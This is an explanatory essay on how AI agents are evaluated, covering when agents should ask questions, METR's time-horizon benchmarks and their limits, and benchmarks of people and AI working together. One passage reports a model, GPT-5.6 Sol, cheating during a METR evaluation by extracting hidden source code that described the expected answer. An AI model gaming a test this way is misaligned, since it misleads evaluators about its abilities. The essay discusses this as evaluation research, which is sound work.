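An agent also interrupts people when it asks them a question, and the disruption depends partly on when it asks. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that people's results on a task vary with the moment of interruption, and Mark and colleagues measured the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions in 2008. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research on natural breakpoints in people's work, where interruptions do the least harm. It also suggests that a question may disrupt the user less while they are already waiting for the agent.

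Waiting for a breakpoint may be best for the person but bad for the task. If the agent doesn't know what the user wants produced, the answer to its question could lose most of its value during the wait. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that, in 300 sessions where agents could ask at any point, none of the three models tended to ask early enough. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

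*When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives a rule for when an agent that is waiting for a reply should keep looking for the answer itself. Another search is worthwhile if

cost of the search < q × (η + w ÷ a)

where q is the chance that the search finds the answer, η is the cost of having the person answer, w is the cost of each minute's delay, and a is the chance in any minute that the person becomes free. Suppose an answer would take five minutes of the person's time, the expected wait is 20 minutes, and each minute of delay is as costly as half a minute of the person's time. A successful search then saves 5 + 10 = 15 minutes. If it has a 10% chance of success, it is worth doing as long as it costs less than 1.5 minutes.

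The wording and usefulness of a question also affect its cost. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge an agent for each question it asks, with surcharges for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

A language model scores each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. Suppose an agent asks a customer to confirm the only order they have placed. If the question scores 16 for readability and 1 for value, its effort score is 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. Asking whether the customer would accept a particular replacement, with scores of 16 and 9, has an effort score of 1.3. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

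In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for eight models on customer-service tasks with a simulated user. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the cost by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. That reward includes what the agents would have earned without asking anything, so the 86–94% overstates how much of the benefit of asking questions they kept. For the same cost, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward from their questions as any other model.

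For some jobs, the agent has to keep quiet until there is something to report. In SentinelBench, a set of 100 tasks from Microsoft, the agent watches a web page until a certain condition is met. In 20 of the tasks, the condition is never met, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends, so agents that give up or raise a false alarm fail.

None of these tests accounts for what the person is doing when the question or report arrives, but two others come closer. *ProAgentBench* (2026) gives a model a series of snapshots of someone's computer activity and scores whether it detects when the person needs help. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) has participants in unscripted group chats judge when an AI's contribution would have been welcome. It accepts several good moments because people in the same conversation often disagree.

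To measure how much an interruption sets someone back, rather than just whether the moment was judged suitable, a tester could give people their own work and have an agent ask them the same question either immediately or at the next breakpoint. The tester would time how long each person takes to get back to full speed and measure how much of the agent's work the delayed answer makes useless.

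## What do time-horizon benchmarks measure and leave out?

In time-horizon benchmarks, the agent gets written instructions and works alone. Nobody answers its questions or changes the task halfway through, whereas tests of interruption need a person or program to interrupt the agent. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of the results has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

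An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

### From timed tasks to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear criteria for success that a program can check. It must also be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

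METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

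The agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The agent should then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

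The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks belonged to which group could get much more out of GPT-5 than one would expect from that average, just as the players in the assembly-line game earned more once they learned where Marvin failed.

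Testers also have to decide whether a run succeeded by acceptable means. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A pass-or-fail score doesn't record whether the model admitted taking the shortcut, which someone working with it would want to know.

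### Why a time horizon is not a running time

A 27-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can run unattended for that long. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. An agent can also run unattended all day, watching a web page for a price to drop, while doing very little work that would take a person any effort.

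Users also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the time horizon. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the curve above, the agent with a four-hour horizon reaches 98% only for tasks of about five minutes. That figure is just an illustration, because existing benchmarks can't measure such high reliability. According to the note, measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

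### The figures in November 2026

In March 2025, the longest 50% time horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

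Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months requires about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This fits with a recent doubling time of 3.6 months if progress sped up during the period, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. METR had to add harder tasks because the old ones could no longer separate the best models. In May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

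Long tasks are also the hardest to time. In the January 2026 version of the benchmark, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The growth rate is less sensitive to such problems than the time horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

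A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Current models have time horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so this affects the interpretation of the trend's earlier years more than its latest ones.

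### What the tasks leave out

METR acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project, while its benchmark tasks come with everything the agent needs. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelance contractor who knows little about the project. Someone who knew the project might do equivalent work much faster. If they needed only 30 minutes, an AI that completed the task would replace half an hour of their work, although the benchmark would record two hours.

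In Clark's terms, the people and AI agents in these tests have some communal common ground with whoever wrote the task, since they know the same programming languages and professional conventions. They have no personal common ground with that person, because they have no shared history. This makes the comparison between people and AI fair, but it removes an advantage that an experienced colleague would have. The benchmark can't measure how well a model would use shared history.

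According to METR's January note, none of the tasks includes repeated interaction with a human, although most human projects that last for months require collaboration. The author asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without any feedback. The benchmark cannot distinguish the two because no task includes a manager.

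Clear specifications remove another part of joint work, because an agent that receives every requirement at the start has little reason to ask what the user meant. The coding agents in SWE-INTERACT lost up to half their score when the requirements emerged during a conversation. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. Code might pass every automatic test even though a colleague could not maintain it.

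The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Scoring these tasks involves human judgement, but the models still do the work alone.

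### Real tasks inside AI companies

Data from AI companies suggest that the omissions matter. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. On the curve used above, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model).

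Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at the 80% success rate. He estimates that benchmark time horizons are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. He concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam estimated the models' time horizons from their scores on a different index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements of those models. The tasks also differ, because METR wants tasks that people can complete, while researchers sometimes delegate things that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. Requiring that the agent succeed without help also changes what counts as success. If a researcher adds one sentence of explanation, that may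 turn an unassisted success into an assisted one, even though the agent did nearly all the work.

This last difference matters most for common ground. An agent working alone may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or only because the researcher forgot to mention a fact it needed. These failures need different fixes, but a success rate for unassisted work counts them together. A company could tell them apart by giving the agent the missing fact and running the task again.

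### The case for testing people and AI together

In the position paper *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should use "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together, more often. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so if every test leaves people out, developers have more reason to build systems that replace people than systems that help them. Joint tests can also directly measure qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability, which have little meaning without a person to be helped or to understand the system. These tests can also be more realistic and more demanding than tests of AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues (2026) also argue for evaluating people and AI together.

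The argument about incentives is plausible but hard to test, because companies also have commercial reasons to automate work. The argument about measurement is stronger. In the puzzle and basket experiments, some of the most important failures occurred in the interaction between partners, such as when people stopped asking questions or accepted descriptions of the wrong basket. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these failures.

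METR has begun to test people and AI together. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

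This design measures how much of a user's own time a better model saves, which is something the user would notice. But it doesn't show what caused the saving. Fable 5 may have been easier to direct, or it may have found better solutions while the person did much the same as before. Recording questions, corrections and abandoned work would help separate these explanations. The pilot also covers only one task, and people might gain much less on a task where success can't be measured as easily as running time.

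### The case for testing AI alone

Testing a model alone takes less human time than testing it jointly with people. METR needs to time people on each task only once and can then reuse those times for every new model. For a benchmark of 100 two-hour tasks, with three people timed on each, this takes 600 hours. In a joint version, people would have to do the tasks again with each model, and they couldn't repeat a task they already knew, so testing ten models would take 6,000 hours and ten sets of participants.

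Testing a model alone is also faster than testing it with people. METR needs about 1,000 runs for one evaluation, which in theory could take a day, but repairs and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least a week or two. Another team can repeat the runs under the same conditions. A joint test is harder to repeat because the results depend on who takes part, how much they have used AI before, and how tired they are.

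This advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Testing whether an agent can do a week's work requires a week's worth of work. Joint tests may avoid some of the expense because they can use short tasks. For example, a misunderstanding about the name of a basket takes only minutes to observe.

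Time horizons are also useful for forecasting, because they put models from different years on one scale. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours. By March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, she had decided that her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 27 hours reported in November are only a little above her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. A joint score would be harder to extrapolate, because people's skill at working with AI also changes from year to year.

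For some risks, evaluators need to test a model without a human partner. An evaluator checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself doesn't need to know how well it repairs misunderstandings with users. A low score on a joint test would not be reassuring, because a model that is a poor partner may still be very capable alone. METR gives priority to evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

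The two kinds of benchmark therefore inform different decisions.

| | Time-horizon benchmark | Joint-work benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | One AI agent's finished work on a task | What a person and an AI achieve together, and how they interact |
| Role of the human | Times the task beforehand and is absent during the AI's attempt | Takes part throughout, or a simulated user does |
| What counts as failure | The work doesn't pass the check, or the agent cheated | Also an unnoticed misunderstanding, a lost instruction, or a result that took the person too much effort |
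| Cost | High for building and timing long tasks, much lower for each further model | New participants for every model, unless a simulated user replaces them |
| Decision it informs | How fast capabilities are growing, and what a model might do without human help | Which model to give to staff, how to design its interface, and how much supervision to plan for |

Time-horizon benchmarks were not designed to help companies choose an assistant. The model with the longest horizon may still be the best choice, but that depends on whether models that perform better alone also perform better when working with people.

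### Do longer horizons make common ground less necessary?

If agents could do ever longer tasks alone, people might eventually need to understand little of each other's work with AI. Experience at the leading companies doesn't yet suggest this will happen. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development.

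The 88% shows that joint work was still the norm, even at a company with some of the best models and strong reasons to automate. But it doesn't measure how much work people did, because a change counts whether someone typed one sentence or rewrote half the code. It is also a share of changes, not hours, so it could stay at 88% while the human part of each change shrank to almost nothing.

Agents with longer time horizons may well need less discussion with their users. A more capable agent can find more of what it needs in the files and makes fewer mistakes that need correcting. Since agents work faster than people, it may also be quicker to let one finish, look at the result and have it start again than to discuss every detail in advance. This works best when the user can judge the result quickly and the agent hasn't done anything irreversible.

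But METR warns in its January note that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, each of which takes more human work. Suppose a user helps an agent ten times for six minutes each, a total of an hour. If a better agent needs help only five times but each problem takes 15 minutes to understand, the total rises to 75 minutes. The user would spend most of that time finding out what the agent has done and why, which is part of establishing common ground.

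Longer tasks are also more likely to include decisions that only the user can make, such as which customers a new feature is for. Suppose each hour of work has a 10% chance of including such a decision. An eight-hour task then has a 57% chance of including at least one, and a 27-hour task has a 94% chance. To keep the chance at 10% for the 27-hour task, the hourly chance would have to fall to about 0.4%.

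Better models can lower this rate by inferring more from the user's past choices, but that also requires common ground, built before the task instead of during it. Some decisions will remain with people because they depend on what people want. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

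Longer time horizons will therefore probably mean fewer exchanges per hour of work, with more depending on each one. A company could check this by recording how many minutes people spend briefing, correcting and reviewing an agent for each hour of human work it replaces. If the minutes fall as tasks get longer, and the results still match what the users wanted, the need for common ground is shrinking. If the minutes fall but people reject more of the finished work, they are only discovering misunderstandings later.

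## Do models that work well alone also work well with others?

A company that chooses an assistant by time horizon assumes the model that does best alone will also do best with the company's staff. Several recent benchmarks test this assumption by scoring the same models with and without a partner. If collaborative skill is partly separate from solo ability, some models should rank differently with a partner than they do alone.

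A model may score lower with a partner than alone because joint tasks are often harder, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model works poorly with others. Suppose model A completes 90% of tasks alone and 60% with a partner, while model B completes 80% and 50%. Both drop 30 points, which could be due to the harder tasks, and A is still the better choice. If B instead completed 70% with a partner, it would do better than A on joint tasks despite its lower solo score, which is much harder to explain by task difficulty alone.

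Solo tasks also have to be hard enough to distinguish the models' abilities. If A and B both complete every task alone, one may do better in the joint test only because it has greater general ability, which the solo tasks were too easy to reveal.

### Mazes with half the map missing

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on text mazes, each a six-by-six grid with walls, a start and a goal. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. Two agents get copies of the same maze with different halves of the cells hidden, so they must exchange information before either can safely plan a route. They move one step at a time and must agree on each step, but they can write to each other however they like. GPT-4.1 then extracts the route from the conversation, and a program checks it against the full maze.

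The score gives credit for partial progress:

score = (a − b) ÷ a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is eight steps and the agents finish two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, first with the full map and then with both half-maps, to account for the difficulty of the task. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse when combining the halves. Almost every model did significantly worse with a copy of itself than it had alone. The table shows results for some of these pairs.

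| Two copies of | Average score | Mazes solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies almost never finished one together. Claude Sonnet 4's score is probably too low, because its copies sometimes split up to explore and the scoring software could not handle that.

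A model working alone wrote out a whole route and could review it before submitting, but a pair could not take back a move once both agents had agreed to it. Some of the gap may therefore come from having to make one irreversible move at a time. A closer control would give a single model both half-maps and make it move under the pair's rules.

General ability may also explain some of the differences between pairs. In mazes larger than six by six, most models working alone with both half-maps did much worse, but GPT-5 and o3 still did well on 12 by 12 grids. They were also among the best in pairs. The small mazes may have been too easy to show how much more capable these two models were than the others.

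Pairs of different models give better evidence that working with others is a separate skill. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84, while two copies of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76. But when each opened a conversation with the weaker Flash-Lite, Flash scored 0.71 and Pro only 0.54. Pro tended to write short messages, which were enough for a copy of itself but made things harder for a weaker partner. This is one reversal among dozens of pairings, so the result needs repeating, but general ability can't explain why the stronger model did worse with the same partner on the same kind of maze.

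### Why the opening message matters

In one failed game, a copy of Grok 3 listed the cells on its map as (row, column) without saying so, while its partner used (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so the first messages didn't reveal the mismatch. The partner then objected that (1,2) was a wall. The first agent accepted this and apologised, even though its own map showed a path there. This is the breakdown Klein and colleagues described in the airline crew, since each agent took the other's words as confirmation of its own understanding.

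o3 avoided this when it opened the conversation. It stated that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listed every cell it could see and asked about the ones it couldn't. GPT-4.1 mini only explained its symbols and suggested sharing what lay around the start.

Davidson and colleagues checked whether this kind of grounding was associated with success in a sample of games from 53 pairings. Each agent earned one point for agreeing on the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the maps. The pair earned up to two more points for merging them early. Across the pairings, the correlation between this grounding score and the maze score was 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead also did better, but planning ahead didn't help pairs that had done none of this grounding.

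Stronger models both do more to establish common ground and solve more tasks, which could explain much of the correlation between the two. The analysis adjusts for strength, but only by sorting the models into three broad groups. An experiment that changed the openings gives more direct evidence.

In this "relay", o3 and a weaker model exchange the first few messages, and a second copy of the weaker model then takes over from o3. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the maze at that point, so it could not have revealed the solution. Its message mainly supplied a clear way to refer to the cells.

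The later o3 joined a conversation between weaker models, the less it helped. o3 tended to adopt the conversation's existing style. Order also mattered in ordinary mixed pairs. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

People usually write the first message to an assistant, so this effect could matter a great deal. But both partners in the mazes were AI models, and nobody ran the same mazes with people. A person might notice the swapped coordinates sooner than Grok 3 did, or might give up sooner. As the matching tasks showed, how well a model works with a copy of itself is a poor guide to how well it will work with a person. The mazes do show that a model able to solve a problem can still fail to establish what it and its partner are talking about.

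### Doing a task and helping someone else do it

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026) compares two roles on seven real-world work tasks. A model either does the task itself or writes guidance for a weaker model, which then does the task. The weaker model is the same throughout, so differences in its results should come from the guidance. A panel of language models compares the finished work in pairs without knowing its source, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

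The models' rankings at doing the tasks and at helping with them were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best at helping. On three tasks, the worker did better with no help than with help from any of the models. Only one model's guidance was better than none on average.

These results fit the idea of a separate skill, but the modest correlation may partly reflect how little the guidance helped. If guidance barely changes what the worker produces, the assistants' scores will lie close together, and small random differences can reorder them. The worker also couldn't reply. A human helper watches for signs of understanding and adjusts the explanation, but these models had to put all their guidance in one message and guess the worker's abilities. *CentaurBench* therefore tests how well a model writes for a weaker reader more than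 how well it collaborates.

### Do the rankings change with a user?

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 93 workers in the US to do 165 tasks from their own occupations, and randomly assigned an AI agent to each of the 386 sessions. An automated grader scored the finished work out of 100.

Some people are better at working with AI than others, so a simple average would favour an agent that happened to get skilled partners. The researchers instead treat each score as a sum:

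y = s_A + s_H + ε

where y is the score, s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the person's skill and ε is everything else. If the same person scores 70 with one agent and 80 with another, the ten-point difference says something about the agents, because the person's skill appears in both scores. Enough overlaps of this kind let the researchers estimate every agent's and every person's skill together.

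When the agents worked alone, Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, beat Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they worked with people, Claude Code ranked first among the three agents that run in a terminal. Claude Cowork, which uses the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface for people who don't program, ranked higher still. Rankings of agents working with people therefore compare whole products, and a better interface can raise a product's rank without any change to the model.

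This is some of the most relevant evidence that rankings change, because the partners were people doing familiar work. But one of the two graders was Claude Code itself, which may favour work done with its own help. Averaging its scores with Gemini CLI's would reduce that bias but not remove it. The formula also doesn't account for task difficulty. Random assignment should even out difficulty across agents given enough sessions, but each agent averaged fewer than 80.

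The formula also assumes that an agent adds the same amount whoever it works with. If common ground depends on the pair, as the matching experiments suggest, some people and agents will do better together than their separate skills predict. *CollabSkill* counts that extra success as noise. A tester would need several sessions with the same pair to detect it.

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) controls the task more tightly. It reports results for 11 models on 101 command-line tasks, each in two versions with the same final check. In one version, the agent gets every requirement at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them and decides whether to authorise risky actions. Each model ran in three harnesses.

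A model's success rate when working alone was a fairly good guide to its success rate with the scripted user. Calculated from the published success rates, the rank correlation between the two is 0.76 with the Codex harness, 0.79 with Terminus-2 and 0.86 with Claude Code, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most models stayed near their original places, but some moved a lot. With Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from second alone, completing 58.5% of the tasks, to seventh with the user, at 49.5%. Qwen3.8 Max rose from sixth to second, going from 45.5% to 61.2%.

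Solo success predicts how the agents behaved along the way much less reliably. Liu and colleagues also scored whether the agents kept the user informed, accepted corrections, checked their work, were honest about problems and asked before risky actions. The rank correlation between solo success and this collaboration score is about 0.75 in the Claude Code harness but close to zero in Terminus-2. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the lowest collaboration scores in every harness.

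The scoring exaggerates such differences. A model gets full credit for a type of situation if it handles at least 75% of the cases perfectly, and none if it handles 74%. The joint score then multiplies the collaboration score by the success rate, so GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 58.5% alone to a joint score of 8.5% does not mean that the share of tasks it completed fell by 50 percentage points.

With the Claude Code harness, the 11 models followed a series of changing requirements in 98.8% of the relevant situations, but kept earlier constraints in only 54.4% and properly handled instructions that conflicted across turns in 29.3%. The models could respond to the latest message while losing what they and the user had already established. A test that gives complete instructions at the start would rarely expose this problem.

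### Better than whom?

Testers can also reach opposite verdicts on the same pair, depending on what they compare it with. If H is the person's score alone, A is the AI's score alone and T is their score together, then

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Augmentation is how much better the person does with the AI than without it, and synergy is how much better the person and AI do together than the better of the two does alone.

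A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average across earlier experiments, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This is called negative synergy. The people may still have done better with the AI than they would have without it. The experiments predate current models, and later studies have found negative synergy in some settings and positive synergy in others.

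The first two rows of the table below come from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), in which people answered questions, saw an AI's response, and then gave a final answer. The study used two old models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The score for people alone combines both groups. The last row comes from *CentaurEval*, a coding benchmark.

| AI partner | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation (points) | Synergy (points) |
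|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 88.4% | 85.1% | +23.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% | 78.7% | 79.5% | +18.3 | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (*CentaurEval*) | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | +12.2 | +12.2 |

People scored 23.9 points higher with GPT-4o than alone, but 3.3 points lower than GPT-4o scored by itself. The gain matters to an employer deciding whether to give staff the tool, and the loss matters when deciding whether a person should review every answer. People working with Llama had better synergy even though they got fewer answers right, because Llama's score alone was easier to beat. Synergy is therefore a bad way to choose between models. Users care about how many answers they get right with a model, and here they got more right with the model that was stronger alone.

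A pair can beat both partners only if the partners are right about different cases and know whom to believe. Suppose that out of 100 cases, an AI gets 80 right, a person gets 60 right, and both are right in 50. At least one of them is right in 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 cases, so a pair that always believed the right partner would score 90. A person who accepts everything the AI suggests scores 80. To do better, the person needs to learn where the AI fails, as players did with Marvin in the assembly-line game.

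Help from an AI can make this harder. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of raters on 3,957 questions. Their accuracy was 62.5% without help, and 61.7% and 64.5% with two kinds of AI assistance. The differences were larger when the questions were split by whether the models got them right. With help, the committees' accuracy fell from about 36% to between 20% and 22% on questions the models got wrong, and rose by 7 to 12 points on questions the models got right. The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused all of this, but we would expect this pattern if people were following the model instead of correcting it.

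### Tasks that need both partners

In *CentaurEval* (2026, first released in December 2025), Luo, Ni and colleagues looked for synergy by designing tasks that neither a person nor an AI could easily do alone. They made basic programming problems difficult for AI by adding vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code, and slow for people by adding repetitive work or unfamiliar tools. They kept a problem only if a baseline model solved no more than 5% of its versions and none of the other leading models they tried solved more than 10%.

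Forty-five students and recent graduates who were skilled at programming with AI each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with an hour for each task. They solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the AI (p = 0.007). On the hardest tasks, success rose from 6.7% to 23.3%, though that is only from two solutions to seven. Claude Sonnet 4 by itself solved three of 450.

The AI's near-zero score results from how the researchers chose the tasks, so it doesn't show how often ordinary programming needs a person. It also means synergy and augmentation are always the same, because the person is always the better partner. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that need a person today may not need one as models improve. They selected the tasks in 2025, and current models may well solve many of them alone.

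*CentaurEval* shows that a model that almost always fails at a task alone can still help a person complete it. A company that dropped every model with a solo score near zero could therefore lose a useful partner. This paper, too, leaves open whether the best model alone is also the best partner, because its comparison of people, AI and pairs uses only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

### Did the partners understand each other?

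A high joint score can come from one partner doing everything. People working with GPT-4o could have raised their score to about 88% by copying every answer, without understanding any of them. This is harder in the mazes because each agent lacks half the map, but only until the agents exchange what they know. Then one can plan the whole route while the other agrees to each step. The agents need common ground about the map to reach that stage, but the final score doesn't show whether both still had it at the end.

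In *CentaurEval*, the AI almost always failed alone, so it can't have done everything when it worked with people. Just over half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, which suggests that it contributed ideas. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in the activity logs of the strongest participants, but they did not measure how much of the improvement came from ideas and how much from speed. People who did all the thinking themselves could still have finished more tasks within the one-hour limit by using the AI to type faster.

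A tester could measure how much a person contributes by adding a run that replaces the person's messages with "carry on". Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks alone, 75% with a person and 73% with the "carry on" messages. Most of the 15-point gain then comes from giving the agent more turns, and at most two points come from what the person told it. If the "carry on" score is 60% instead, the gain comes from what the person told it.

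Even then, the person may just have supplied a missing fact. To test for common ground, the tester could give the person and the agent different facts, let them work, and then ask each privately what the other knows and what they have agreed on. The tester would then change one of those facts for the person alone and see whether the agent learns of the change and adjusts its work. A pair in which the AI does everything would fail this test, though it would still do well on tasks that don't require the person's information.

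## Which of these measurements can be trusted?

Many tests of joint work replace the human partner with a language model, use another model to label the conversation, or ask people afterwards how the work felt. Any of these methods can distort a result, even in a well-designed test. Since 2025, several teams have checked the methods against what people do.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

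With simulated users, testers don't have to recruit new people for every model and can repeat a conversation thousands of times under the same conditions. But simulated users are useful only if real people would produce similar results.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders for a customer. 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

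The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers. The researchers counted most of these features with word lists and text patterns, so the figures are approximate.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

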